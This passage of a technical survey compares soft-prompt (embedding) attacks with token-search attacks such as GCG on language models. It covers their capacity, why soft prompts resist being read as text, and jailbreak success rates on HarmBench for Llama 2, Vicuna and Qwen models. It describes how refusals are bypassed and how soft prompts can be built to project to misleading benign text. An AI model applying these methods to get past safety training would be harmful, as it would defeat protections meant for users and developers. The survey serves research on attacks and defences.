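Fort made the comparison with hard tokens on only one model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia. The search went through the first $a$ positions one at a time and tried every token in the vocabulary at each. For a 50% success rate, forcing one random token took 11.7 attack tokens, forcing two took 16.7 and forcing four took 33.4. The average, weighted toward the more precise measurements, is about 8 attack tokens per forced token. On the same model, one vector controlled 24.2 tokens, so forcing one token took about 1/24 of a vector.

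One vector therefore gave as much control as about 200 tokens, whereas counting bits predicts 525. The token attack gave more control per bit, with a resistance of 8.3 against 21.7 for vectors. These differ by a factor of 2.6, and Fort describes the control per bit as "surprisingly similar".

A factor of 2.6 is close for such a crude theory, given that the raw difference was 200-fold. But the agreement depends on how many bits we count for each number in a vector. The computer stores each number in 16 bits, and Fort thinks it very likely that the model doesn't use all of them. If it used only about 6, the two resistances would be equal, and if it used 3, vectors would be the more efficient attack.

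The comparison also depends on how well each search works, as well as on the two spaces being searched. Choosing tokens one position at a time can miss a combination that works only as a whole, so the best string may need fewer than 8 tokens. Three hundred steps of Adam may also fall short of the best vector. Fort suggests instead that tokens are efficient because training taught the model to respond to them and never to arbitrary vectors.

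### Over 1,500 tokens in one vector

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text a vector can hold, for the purpose of compression rather than attack. The researchers placed one trainable vector in front of a frozen model and optimised it separately for each text to make the model reproduce that text. Their standard was stricter than Fort's because the model had to predict at least 99% of the tokens correctly, again with the correct earlier tokens supplied. Llama-3.1-8B met this standard for passages from books of up to 1,568 tokens. The limit was the same for stories published after the model's release, which it could not have seen in training.

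For strings of random words, the limit was 792 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much the vector reduced the text's total surprise to the model, and the average was similar for all three kinds of text, at about 4,870 bits for books, 4,770 for the new stories and 4,540 for random words. Ordinary prose has less surprise per token, so the same reduction covers more tokens. They found that the model reproduces a text almost perfectly when the text's total surprise is below a threshold specific to that model.

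Their results for random words overlap with Fort's on three Pythia models:

| Model | Numbers per embedding | Tokens per vector, half correct (Fort) | Attack resistance $\chi$ (Fort) | Random-word tokens per vector, 99% correct (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 | – |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 | 72 |
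| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 | – |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | – | – | 316 |

The last column is higher despite the stricter standard. One reason is that a tokeniser often cuts a rare word into several tokens, and the later pieces are easy to guess from the first. Oddly, Fort found less control per vector in Pythia-2.8B than in the smaller Pythia-1.4B. Kuratov and colleagues found the same with passages from books, where the limits were 128 tokens for Pythia-2.8B and 160 for Pythia-1.4B.

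Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B have embeddings of the same length, but a vector can store more than twice as many random-word tokens in Llama. Dividing the vector's 32,768 bits by the measured reduction in surprise gives about 14 input bits per output bit for Llama and 30 for Pythia. Kuratov and colleagues attribute newer models' better use of the vector to better pretraining. If they are right, attack resistance depends on how developers train a model, and better-trained models are easier to control through their vectors.

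The number of tokens that the vectors could hold grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as in Fort's law. In Llama-3.2-1B, sixteen vectors held 7,168 tokens, or 448 each, compared with 512 for a single vector. Since a single vector can carry a text that the model has never seen, auditors who use soft prompts to recover supposedly forgotten knowledge have to rule out that the soft prompt itself supplied the answer.

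Most attacks need only a small part of this capacity. In the earlier example, the target "It is five" had a loss of about 5.5 nats, or 8 bits. A 20-token suffix from a vocabulary of 32,000 contains about 300 bits. At the resistance of 8.3 that Fort measured for tokens, 8 bits of output would take about 66 bits of input, or four to five tokens. This estimate is rough because the 8.3 comes from one very small model with random targets, and because counting strings can't guarantee that any particular one works. Still, when a soft-prompt attack reaches a short and plausible target and a hard-token attack doesn't, a shortage of bits is unlikely to be the reason, and the difficulty of the search is a better explanation.

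### What a prefix cannot change

Capacity measures how long a text the attacker can dictate. A universal attack instead has to make the model respond suitably to requests the attacker never saw. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) studied both problems in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* and got opposite answers for the two.

On the first, they constructed a Transformer in which one soft token can produce any output of a given length. The construction is a lookup table. Number the tokens from 1 to $V$ and let the soft token be

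$$s = \left(\frac{Y_1 - 1}{V}, \dots, \frac{Y_N - 1}{V}\right),$$

where $Y_1, \dots, Y_N$ is the text that the model should write. With a vocabulary of ten, the soft token (0.2, 0.6, 0) makes the model write tokens 3, 7 and 1. The network only has to read off one entry at each step. A similar construction lets one soft token specify a reply to every possible one-token request. There are $V^V$ such tables of replies, and one hard token can select at most $V$ of them.

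Real models don't have weights like these, but the extra freedom of a soft token still gives some extra control over them. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it produced 24,426 different completions. By varying one soft token, they found 46,812 different ten-token completions without searching exhaustively.

The limits come from the way attention works. Attention gives each position a set of weights over the positions it reads from, and these weights add up to one. Let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $t_i$ the resulting output at position $i$. The score behind each weight depends only on the vectors at $i$ and $j$. A soft token $s$ placed in front leaves those scores alone and adds one more competitor. If it takes a share $\alpha_i$ of the attention at position $i$, then

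$$A'_{ij} = (1 - \alpha_i)\,A_{ij}, \qquad t'_i = (1 - \alpha_i)\,t_i + \alpha_i\, W_V s,$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns each vector into the content that attention passes on.

Suppose a position in "What is two plus two?" gives 60% of its attention to "plus" and 30% to the first "two". A soft token that takes half the attention reduces these to 30% and 15%. The ratio stays at two to one, whatever numbers the soft token contains. The soft token also pushes the output towards $W_V s$, a direction that is the same for every request. Fine-tuning the weights can change the attention scores, so it can make the model attend to a different part of the request. Several soft tokens can push the output in several directions. But Petrov and colleagues found that in trained prefixes, the attention across the prefix positions hardly changed with the input, so the extra directions went mostly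 unused.

To see this in practice, they trained very small Transformers on number puzzles. A model with one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning scored 0%. They then trained a model with four heads on a mixture of four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two. A prefix could select any of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

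A prefix can combine skills. In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, prefix-tuning reached 93% on sorting in ascending order and then adding one, a combination that was new to the model. It reached only 1% on a counting task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. The number of trainable values wasn't the obstacle, because in a four-layer model with the same training, a small adjustment to the weights with as many trainable values as the prefix reached 92% on the counting task, while the prefix scored 0%.

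These experiments used prefix-tuning, which sets vectors in every layer and can imitate any soft prompt of the same length. So if no prefix can do a task, no soft prompt of that length placed before the input can either. The zero scores alone can't prove that no prefix works, because the optimiser may have failed to find one that does. For the single-layer sorting model, the attention equation gives a reason to think none exists.

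Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts of all kinds mainly bring out or combine skills the model already has. They add that the success of adversarial prompts shows that current alignment methods "just mask the undesirable skills rather than removing them". The lookup table shows how this fits with the large capacity of a vector. A vector can store enough to dictate a fixed text, but answering a new request takes computation that depends on the request, and the attacker has to rely on the model for that. Fort's results on shared vectors fit this distinction, since each new context with an unrelated target used up more of the same vector's capacity.

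It is less clear how far the result applies to attacks. For a soft prompt, the equation is exact only in the first layer, because that layer's shifted outputs feed into the next layer and can change its attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues show that in a simplified two-layer model this indirect influence is more restricted than fine-tuning, but they leave its extent in large models open. They also say that their results don't necessarily cover soft or hard prompts placed after the request. Suffix positions can attend to the request, so a suffix's effect in later layers may differ from one request to the next. GCG and the soft-prompt attack by Schwinn and colleagues both use a suffix in their standard form.

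### Universality, and a limit that soft prompts share

Later work by Petrov and colleagues, which seems at first to reverse their conclusion, proves that a Transformer with suitable weights can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function given the right prefix. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), one attention head is enough, but the number of layers has to grow in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses only eight layers and short prompts, but requires an unusual activation function in the first layer.

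The results are compatible because the universality proofs use specially constructed weights, while an attacker has to work with the weights the developer trained. The constructed network treats its prefix as a program and can run a different program without changing its attention pattern. The proofs therefore rule out a general theorem that prefixes are weak in every Transformer, but they don't establish how strong prefixes are in any existing chat model. Text is also discrete, and the survey lists discrete functions as unexplored.

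Genewein and colleagues found a different kind of limit with their coin-flip model. They looked for a prefix that would prepare it to predict a coin whose chance of heads was either 20% or 80%, with both equally likely. An ideal predictor would give both possibilities equal weight at first and settle on one after a few flips. But a predictor that starts by giving every bias equal probability can't reach that initial state from flips alone, because any sequence of flips gives it a distribution over biases with a single peak, and this task requires two.

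This argument covers only token strings, because a free vector doesn't correspond to any sequence of flips. Soft prompts could therefore have escaped the limit, but six vectors improved the predictions without reaching the optimum, and using 25 didn't help. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum, as did LoRA, which trains a small additive change to the weights.

A soft prompt can make a Transformer do something it did not learn in training, at least on a simple task, which complicates the view that prompts only bring out existing skills. When Genewein and colleagues trained soft prompts for an untrained Transformer with random weights, its predictions came close to optimal, both for the two-coin task and for coins of any bias. The other kinds of prefix had little effect, as did soft prompts on an LSTM, an older type of network. The Transformer's predictions became much worse after 50 flips,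 the length used to optimise the prefix. Coin flips are also an easy case, since a layer that averages over earlier positions already does most of the counting.

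## Why a soft prompt cannot simply be read back as text

A soft prompt takes far less computation to find than a token string, so it would be useful to convert soft prompts into text. An attacker could type the text into a chat window, and an auditor could read it to learn what the vectors make a model do. Researchers often call soft prompts uninterpretable, which can mean three different things. The first is that replacing each vector with the nearest token destroys the effect, and there is strong evidence for this. The second is that no text has the same effect, which nobody has shown for soft prompts in general. The third is that nobody can describe in words what a soft prompt does, and attempts to do so have had mixed success.

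### Soft prompts that project to a chosen text

In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested projection by trying to mislead it. They looked for soft prompts that solve one task but project to a text about something else. Their projection replaces each soft token $s_i$ with the vocabulary token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it:

$$\mathrm{Proj}(s_i) = \arg\max_v \; s_i \cdot E_v.$$

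GPT-2, the model they used, makes the same comparison after its last layer to score possible next tokens. To pull a soft prompt of length $L$ towards a chosen text $x_1, \dots, x_L$, they added a second term to the usual training loss $\ell$:

$$\ell(s) + \frac{\gamma}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert s_i - E_{x_i} \rVert^2.$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning, and with a very large $\gamma$ the soft prompt becomes the embedded text itself. The main results use $\gamma = 0.01$.

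The researchers tested GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on five kinds of text classification. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 random sentences from a large text corpus. Each search started at the embeddings of the chosen text and ran for 2,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained a soft prompt of the same length from the same starting point, without the second term.

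| Task | Accuracy, free soft prompt | Accuracy, soft prompt tied to unrelated text | Relative loss | Word overlap between projection and chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two grades (SST-2) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five grades (SST-5) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News by topic (AGNews) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
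| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% usually means that one word differs. One soft prompt sorted news stories with 89.2% accuracy but projected, word for word, to an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another graded film reviews about as well as an unconstrained soft prompt but projected to a line of computer code that keeps a number within a range.

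Some of the stray words, meaning those that failed to match the chosen text, seem related to the task. In two of the film-review examples, the stray word was "terrible", which is one of the five grades, and accuracy was one to three points higher than with the soft prompt that matched perfectly. Stray words might therefore be a clue, but an auditor who doesn't know the chosen text can't tell which words are stray.

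If projections reflected what a soft prompt does, it should be easier to train one that projects to a correct description of its task than one that projects to an irrelevant text. Khashabi and colleagues repeated the experiment with five correct descriptions of each task. The average relative loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for the irrelevant texts.

Very short prompts were harder to make misleading. With four soft tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%, but with 14 or more it was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy was small. Misleading prompts were easier to make for larger models. On the two-grade film reviews, the relative loss of accuracy fell from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to 0.2% for the largest, with 1.5 billion.

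The experiment shows that a plausible projection is no evidence of what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a supplier who sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants. The projection could be a fair description of the task even if the soft prompt discriminates against a minority. The experiment doesn't show that an ordinary soft prompt will project to a plausible but false sentence, because the researchers found these prompts through a deliberate search that began at the misleading text.

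### The region around each token

The vocabulary is finite and the embedding space is continuous, so projecting vectors to their nearest tokens must send many vectors to the same token. To prove this for ordinary distance, let $r$ be the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other embedding. By the triangle inequality, any vector less than $r/2$ from the token's embedding is closer to it than to any other. The infinitely many vectors within that radius therefore all project to the same token. Khashabi and colleagues prove this for every measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

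The dot product isn't a distance, so the proof doesn't cover the projection they used in the experiments. Lengthening a vector doesn't change which token has the highest dot product with it, so with the dot product each region is a cone that extends outwards without limit. Some tokens may have no region at all, because a token whose embedding is a weighted average of others can never have a higher dot product than all of them. A token's own embedding can also project to a different token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the embedding of P has a dot product of 0.89 with itself and 1.02 with Q.

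Requiring a soft prompt to project to a chosen text leaves an attacker almost as free as before. An embedding in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so a soft prompt of 14 tokens has 17,920. For each soft token to project to a particular word, its dot product with that word's embedding must be larger than its dot products with the 50,256 others. These inequalities limit how much the numbers can change, but all 17,920 can still change a little, whereas typing the text would hold every one of them constant.

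Small movements within a region are enough because the model processes the exact vector, not the name of its region. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that depth is responsible, since each layer can amplify small differences in its input. The results for the four sizes of GPT-2 are consistent with this. However, the larger versions also have longer embeddings, which give the attacker more numbers to adjust, so these results can't separate the effect of depth from that of embedding length.

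The regions also cause problems for methods that search for readable prompts through the continuous space. An optimiser searching for a vector that performs well and projects to fluent text can find one that solves the task but projects to a fluent sentence about something else. PEZ avoids this problem because it computes the loss on real tokens.

### Where ordinary soft prompts end up

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. Khashabi and colleagues found good soft prompts very close to ordinary sentences. These findings are compatible because good soft prompts can exist in both places, and an optimiser that isn't constrained to stay near real text may well move away from it.

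Projection fails close to real text because the nearest token, though clear, reveals little about the behaviour. It also fails far from real text, where the nearest token may be hardly any closer than thousands of others. Maher's online article *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. The nearest tokens to a soft prompt that makes the model answer concisely were "London" and words in Bengali, Chinese and Korean that mean "of individuals", "to intimidate" and "became". All had a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with the soft prompt, or an angle of about 85 degrees.

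A cosine of 0.09 is about what chance would produce. The model has roughly 262,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 2,560 numbers. If those embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the best match for a random vector would have a cosine of about 0.09. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that these nearest tokens contained little or no information about the soft prompt.

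Akar ran the most direct test, converting working soft prompts into text and using the text in their place. The soft prompts were 20-token suffixes that made small chat models answer most English questions in German. Akar replaced each soft token with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. The resulting text produced no German answers.

Akar's hard-token search found strings that work on these models, so the failure was in the conversion and isn't evidence that text can't elicit the behaviour.

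### Searching for text with the same effect

To decide whether a text has the same effect as another prompt, we need a measure of effect. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compared the replies that two prompts make likely. For an original prompt $p^*$ and a candidate $p$, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$d(p^*, p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)}\big[\log P(y \mid p^*) - \log P(y \mid p)\big].$$

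The divergence measures how much less probable sampled replies $y$ to the original prompt become, on average, when the candidate replaces that prompt. It is zero only if the two prompts give every possible reply the same probability.

One experiment took 100 ordinary instructions, had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each, and used GCG to find a string that made those replies as probable as possible. For comparison, GPT-4 guessed each instruction from the replies. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4's guess was a question about aerating soil in a garden, with a divergence of 19.4 from the original instruction. GCG's string had a divergence of 3.7 and contained "aerate soil" and part of the word "ways" among fragments of other languages.

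A divergence of 3.7 means that a typical reply to the original instruction is about 40 times less probable after the GCG string, compared with over 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's guess. These factors apply to whole replies, so the difference at any one token can be small. Across the 100 instructions, GCG beat GPT-4's guess 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens and 92% when it started from one of GPT-4's guesses. For some instructions, though, even the best string had a divergence above 10.

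Melamed and colleagues show that very different texts, some of them gibberish, can have nearly the same effect. But all their originals were text, so there was always a text with exactly the same effect, the original itself. They didn't test the claim that no text has the same effect as a soft prompt, because they didn't start from a soft prompt and look for a text to match it.

Some soft prompts do have a close text equivalent. Maher trained four soft tokens to make a model behave as if it had received the instruction "Be concise." They closed 97% of the KL divergence between the model with the instruction and the model without it. Melamed and colleagues trained a soft prompt on replies to a text prompt, and its effect converged to that of the text as they added more replies.

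For soft prompts trained on a task, the evidence is less direct. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained soft prompts for hundreds of language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The soft prompts averaged about 0.7, while written instructions for the same tasks scored about 0.2 on the training tasks. A plain description of a task is therefore not equivalent to a soft prompt trained on it. But they didn't search for the best possible text, and a longer prompt with worked examples and an exact answer format might have scored much higher.

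The main difficulty with any general claim is that a text matching a soft prompt may have to be many times longer than the soft prompt, as the coin-flip experiment by Genewein and colleagues suggests. A vector that stores a long random text also has no short text equivalent, but a capable chat model could still produce the same output if the prompt contained the text and a request to repeat it.

Showing that no text works for a particular soft prompt would take a proof or an exhaustive search, and there are far too many strings to try them all. A failed GCG run covers only a tiny fraction of them.

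### Asking a model to describe a soft prompt

A description doesn't have to work as a prompt. It only has to be accurate, which may be easier to achieve. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used the model itself to write descriptions, with a method they call InSPEcT:

1. Run the model on the soft prompt and store the vectors that it computes at each position in a chosen layer.
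2. Write a second prompt with several example descriptions of classification tasks, followed by one placeholder token for each soft token.
3. While the model processes the second prompt, overwrite the vectors at the placeholders, in a chosen layer, with the stored ones.
4. Let the model continue the text. If it processes the stored vectors as a task description, it should write one in the same format as the examples.

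They tested this on two Llama chat models with soft prompts of 7 to 56 tokens. They scored each description by the share of the task's class labels it included and by its word overlap with descriptions written in advance. The best descriptions included every label and reached an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9. Descriptions improved with the soft prompt's accuracy on its task and with its length. The researchers left TREC out of the results because accuracy and description quality were both low.

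Counting labels is a weak test of faithfulness because training pushes the soft prompt to make the model write "positive" or "negative", which may make those words more likely in anything the model writes next, including a description. In a clear example from Maher's article, a soft prompt trained to make the model respond in Spanish led it to write all its descriptions in Spanish, and most of them didn't name the instruction.

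A second experiment by Ramati and colleagues is more convincing because it used the descriptions to predict errors. They trained soft prompts on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. SNLI has known flaws that let a model guess the label from single words, such as "outside", which is correlated with the second sentence following. When the model's description of a soft prompt included one of these words, the model was more likely to overuse the matching label on examples that contained the word. There was no such bias on average when the description left the word out. This is still a correlation, and they say they didn't run the causal test, which would be to change the description, turn it back into a soft prompt and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

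InSPEcT also depends heavily on the choice of layers. A model with 32 layers has 1,024 combinations of source and target layer, and Kongsomjit and colleagues found that most gave nonsense. Even after they tuned the choice of layers, InSPEcT recovered none of the class labels on a new collection of classification tasks.

They instead fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model to translate soft prompts into task descriptions, using pairs of the two as training data. On held-out tasks from the new collection, its output included 80% of the class labels. They also trained a second translator on a wider range of language tasks and used its descriptions as prompts. These prompts scored 0.22 on held-out tasks, or 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

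The 32% figure understates how much the translator recovered, since even correct instructions don't score much higher than 0.22. A quarter of the translations did at least as well as the correct instructions, and 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. However, the researchers generated ten translations for each task and kept the one that scored best on the task's training data, which an auditor who doesn't know what a soft prompt is for wouldn't have.

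Fluent translations can also be completely wrong. Given a soft prompt for sorting film reviews into five grades, the translator described a task of sorting sentences into invitations, calls for retweets and information, and nothing in the wording revealed the error. Even the accurate translations describe only the task, because the training pairs contained no information about how a soft prompt solves it. An attack can depend on that method, as with the soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly.

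Ordinary training places the soft tokens in front of the user's message. Maher instead trained them inside short phrases such as "Be ___", "Act ___" and "You should ___", varying the phrase from step to step. When asked what the soft tokens for concise answers meant, the model wrote "Be concise." and several close variants. After ordinary training, it had written "Rewrite." and a muddled sentence about summarising the instruction concisely. For the Spanish soft prompt, the model now answered in English that the instruction was to speak in Spanish.

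This is a better test than most because the correct description was known in advance, but it covered only two instructions on one small model, and Maher calls the evidence preliminary. The soft prompts also produced very different internal activations from the text. The instruction to be concise activated 532 of the features that a sparse autoencoder (a tool for splitting activations into recognisable concepts) had learned to detect. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these and the one trained inside phrases activated 36, or about 7%, although both reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly.

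In a further test, Maher produced the target, a literary style, by altering the model's activations. No instruction lay behind the style, so there was no correct answer to compare with the model's descriptions of the soft prompt, which included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and names of people who don't exist. The method also requires control over training, so it can't help an auditor read an attack that someone has already optimised in the ordinary way.

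Very little of this work deals with soft prompts built to attack a model. *LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) had models put adversarial soft prompts into words. The resulting text was fluent and often seemed unrelated to the request, but *LARGO* evaluated it by attack success, which doesn't measure whether the text faithfully describes the soft prompt.

### Text that people cannot read

A string found by GCG has none of these conversion problems, since it consists of real tokens, but it is usually still gibberish. In the terms of *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025), it is faithful but usually not scrutable. A prompt is faithful if its vectors are the embeddings of real tokens, so that the text is exactly what the model receives. It is scrutable if a person can make sense of it, and the paper uses low perplexity as a stand-in for this.

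Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. A perplexity of 3,000 means that the model gave each token, on average, a probability of about 1 in 3,000. Li and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of successful 200-token GCG suffixes. The averages ranged from about 3,000 to 4,600, depending on the target model and the set of requests. For AutoDAN, an attack that starts from human-written prompts, they ranged from 105 to 150.

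Both the recognisable words in a GCG string and the tokens that look like noise affect the model's replies. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing one token at a time with a marker for unknown text, which generally changed the replies more for optimised strings than for ordinary instructions. Shuffling the tokens had less consistent effects, doing less damage to optimised strings than to ordinary instructions on the Pythia models but more on Mistral-7B. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) reports that earlier research found that optimised prompts and comparable natural text often follow different paths through a model's layers.

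The search may produce gibberish because nothing in it favors readable text. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the problem is ill-posed, meaning that more than one prompt can produce the desired answer. This fits Akar's finding that starting the search from "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's made almost no difference to the success rate. Akar concludes that the search doesn't preserve coherence between tokens.

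Adding a preference for readable text to the search has had mixed results. Melamed and colleagues added a penalty for improbable wording. The strings became somewhat more fluent, but the unpenalised version matched the original instruction better 70% of the time. They also removed about 15,000 tokens that are rare in English from a vocabulary of 32,000. This got rid of the strange characters without significantly changing how well the strings matched, and the results were still garbled. Nando Tezoh and colleagues instead treat the prompt as an unknown to infer from the answer,

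$$P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{answer}) \propto P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{prompt}),$$

where the last factor favours natural wording. They sample prompts from this distribution and report that the results are both readable and effective.

Akar took a finished suffix that made Gemma-2-2B answer many different questions in German and had another model rewrite it as fluent text of the same length. GPT-5.5's rewrite produced German answers 70% of the time, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's never did. GPT-5.5's success may not show that it understood how the suffix worked, because recognising that the suffix had something to do with German would have been enough.

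## Attack experiments on the same models

When a soft-prompt attack beats a hard-token attack on the same model, there are two possible explanations. Perhaps no token string of that length works as well as the best vectors, or perhaps a good string exists and the search missed it. Write $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ for the loss that an attack actually reaches. The difference between the two attacks is then

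$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{hard}} - \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{soft}} = \underbrace{\big(\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{hard}} - \min_{\text{tokens}} \mathcal{L}\big)}_{\text{missed by the hard search}} + \underbrace{\big(\min_{\text{tokens}} \mathcal{L} - \inf_{\text{vectors}} \mathcal{L}\big)}_{\text{cost of using tokens}} - \underbrace{\big(\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{soft}} - \inf_{\text{vectors}} \mathcal{L}\big)}_{\text{missed by the soft search}}$$

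In the earlier example with tokens R, P and Q, GCG with a shortlist of one never got below a loss of 4.01, although Q has a loss of 1.00 and the best soft prompt has a loss of zero. About three quarters of the gap between GCG and the soft prompt came from the search failing to find Q, and one quarter came from having to use tokens.

Experiments on real models can measure only the left-hand side. Many comparisons don't measure it, because they report success rates instead of losses and sometimes score the two attacks by different rules.

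### Soft prompts and GCG on Llama 2 and Vicuna

Schwinn and colleagues published two versions of their experiments on refusals. The first, a preprint, used 520 harmful requests and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The cumulative success rate counts a request as broken if any reply during the optimisation meets this criterion. It was 100% on every model except Vicuna, where attacks with a single soft token reached 99.4%, failing on about three requests.

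They quoted GCG's success rates from Zou and colleagues, 56% on Llama 2 and 99% on Vicuna. On Vicuna, having to use tokens therefore barely lowered the attacker's success rate. On Llama 2, the soft-prompt attack's rate is 12.5 percentage points above GCG's if it gets only one scored reply per request, which is the 68.5% mentioned earlier. Most of the apparent 44-point gap comes from scoring more than one reply.

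The later version, published at the NeurIPS conference, is better evidence because it uses a stricter judge. The requests come from HarmBench, a public test set whose classifier checks whether each reply does what was asked. Schwinn and colleagues ran the soft-prompt attack for 200 steps and scored a reply at every tenth step, so the attack had 20 chances to succeed on each request. The cumulative success rate was again 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, as well as on two models hardened against attacks. It was also 100% on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has ten times as many parameters as Llama-2-7B-Chat.

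In the same version, they ran GCG and three other text attacks with the settings from the original papers. Only one of the four had a success rate similar to the soft prompts', and it needs a template written by hand for each model. Since that attack is entirely text, a shortage of effective strings can't be the main reason the other text attacks did worse on the same models. Length may be part of the reason, because a template can be much longer than a GCG suffix.

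The scoring may favour soft prompts. Schwinn and colleagues had the model generate 100 tokens after the request, the soft prompt and the target, which is the opening of the desired reply. If they supplied that opening themselves, the model was continuing a reply that already agreed to comply. A GCG suffix usually has to make the model write the opening itself.

### One scored reply or twenty

Scoring 20 replies instead of one can raise a success rate enormously. If every reply had an independent 20% chance of success, the rate for a single reply would be 20% and the cumulative rate 98.8%:

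$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{20} \approx 0.988.$$

Each soft prompt in an optimisation run differs only slightly from the previous one, so the replies aren't independent and the real increase is probably smaller. But a cumulative rate of 100% is still a poor measure of how reliable any one soft prompt is.

Cumulative scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed replies. Over 20 independent replies to a request that the attack never really broke, the chance of at least one false success is

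$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%.$$

Schwinn and colleagues defend the cumulative rate by arguing that a model shouldn't give a harmful reply even once over many attempts. This makes sense for an attacker who has the weights and can generate replies until one is good enough, but less sense if the attacker can't recognise a good reply. For example, someone who doesn't know the answer to a question may get 20 different answers and be unable to tell which is right.

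Schwinn and colleagues describe the 20 checks only for the soft-prompt attack. A fair comparison on this measure would also require scoring GCG's current suffix at 20 points in its search.

The last soft prompt in a run isn't necessarily the best one either. In the preprint's tests on new requests, universal soft prompts from the final step did worse than earlier ones in every setting. On Vicuna, the success rate of universal attacks also fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as the number of soft tokens increased. Adding soft tokens can't make the best possible soft prompt worse, provided some value of the extra vectors leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the decline probably comes from the optimisation. A likely cause is overfitting, in which the attack keeps making the target opening more probable after this has stopped improving the rest of the reply.

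### Fine-tuning as an alternative

To compare soft prompts with fine-tuning, Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 for 50 steps on 100 harmful conversations from an Anthropic dataset, using a low-memory method called QLoRA. They also optimised a universal soft prompt on half of the HarmBench requests. The fine-tuned model complied with 88.8% of the other half of the HarmBench requests. The soft prompt reached the same rate after nine steps and 91.6% after 20, while using less memory than fine-tuning.

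HarmBench has 200 standard requests, so the difference of 2.8 points is at most three requests. The comparison also favored the soft prompt, which was trained on data from the same test set as the new requests, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. The soft prompt's lower computation is a better reason to prefer it than the small difference in success.

### Both attacks on three models

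Ciosek and colleagues ran both kinds of attack themselves on three models, with requests from HarmBench. These are the success rates for ten steps of their size-limited continuous attack on the request's embeddings and for their 25-step version of GCG:

| Model | Changed embeddings, 10 steps | GCG, 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1% | 49.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.3% | 17.2% |

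The continuous attack succeeded more often than GCG on every model, by 23 to 32 percentage points, and GCG took several times as long per request. The continuous attack was also tested on harder requests, because Ciosek and colleagues left out those that the model would answer without an attack. GCG's percentages appear to cover all 320 requests in the test set.

The results don't isolate the effect of using hard tokens, because GCG added a suffix and minimised the loss on an affirmative opening, while the continuous attack changed the request itself and used a different objective. Neither search seems to have reached its limit. GCG ran for 25 steps, compared with the 500 that Zou and colleagues used, and the continuous attack was still improving on all three models between five and ten steps.

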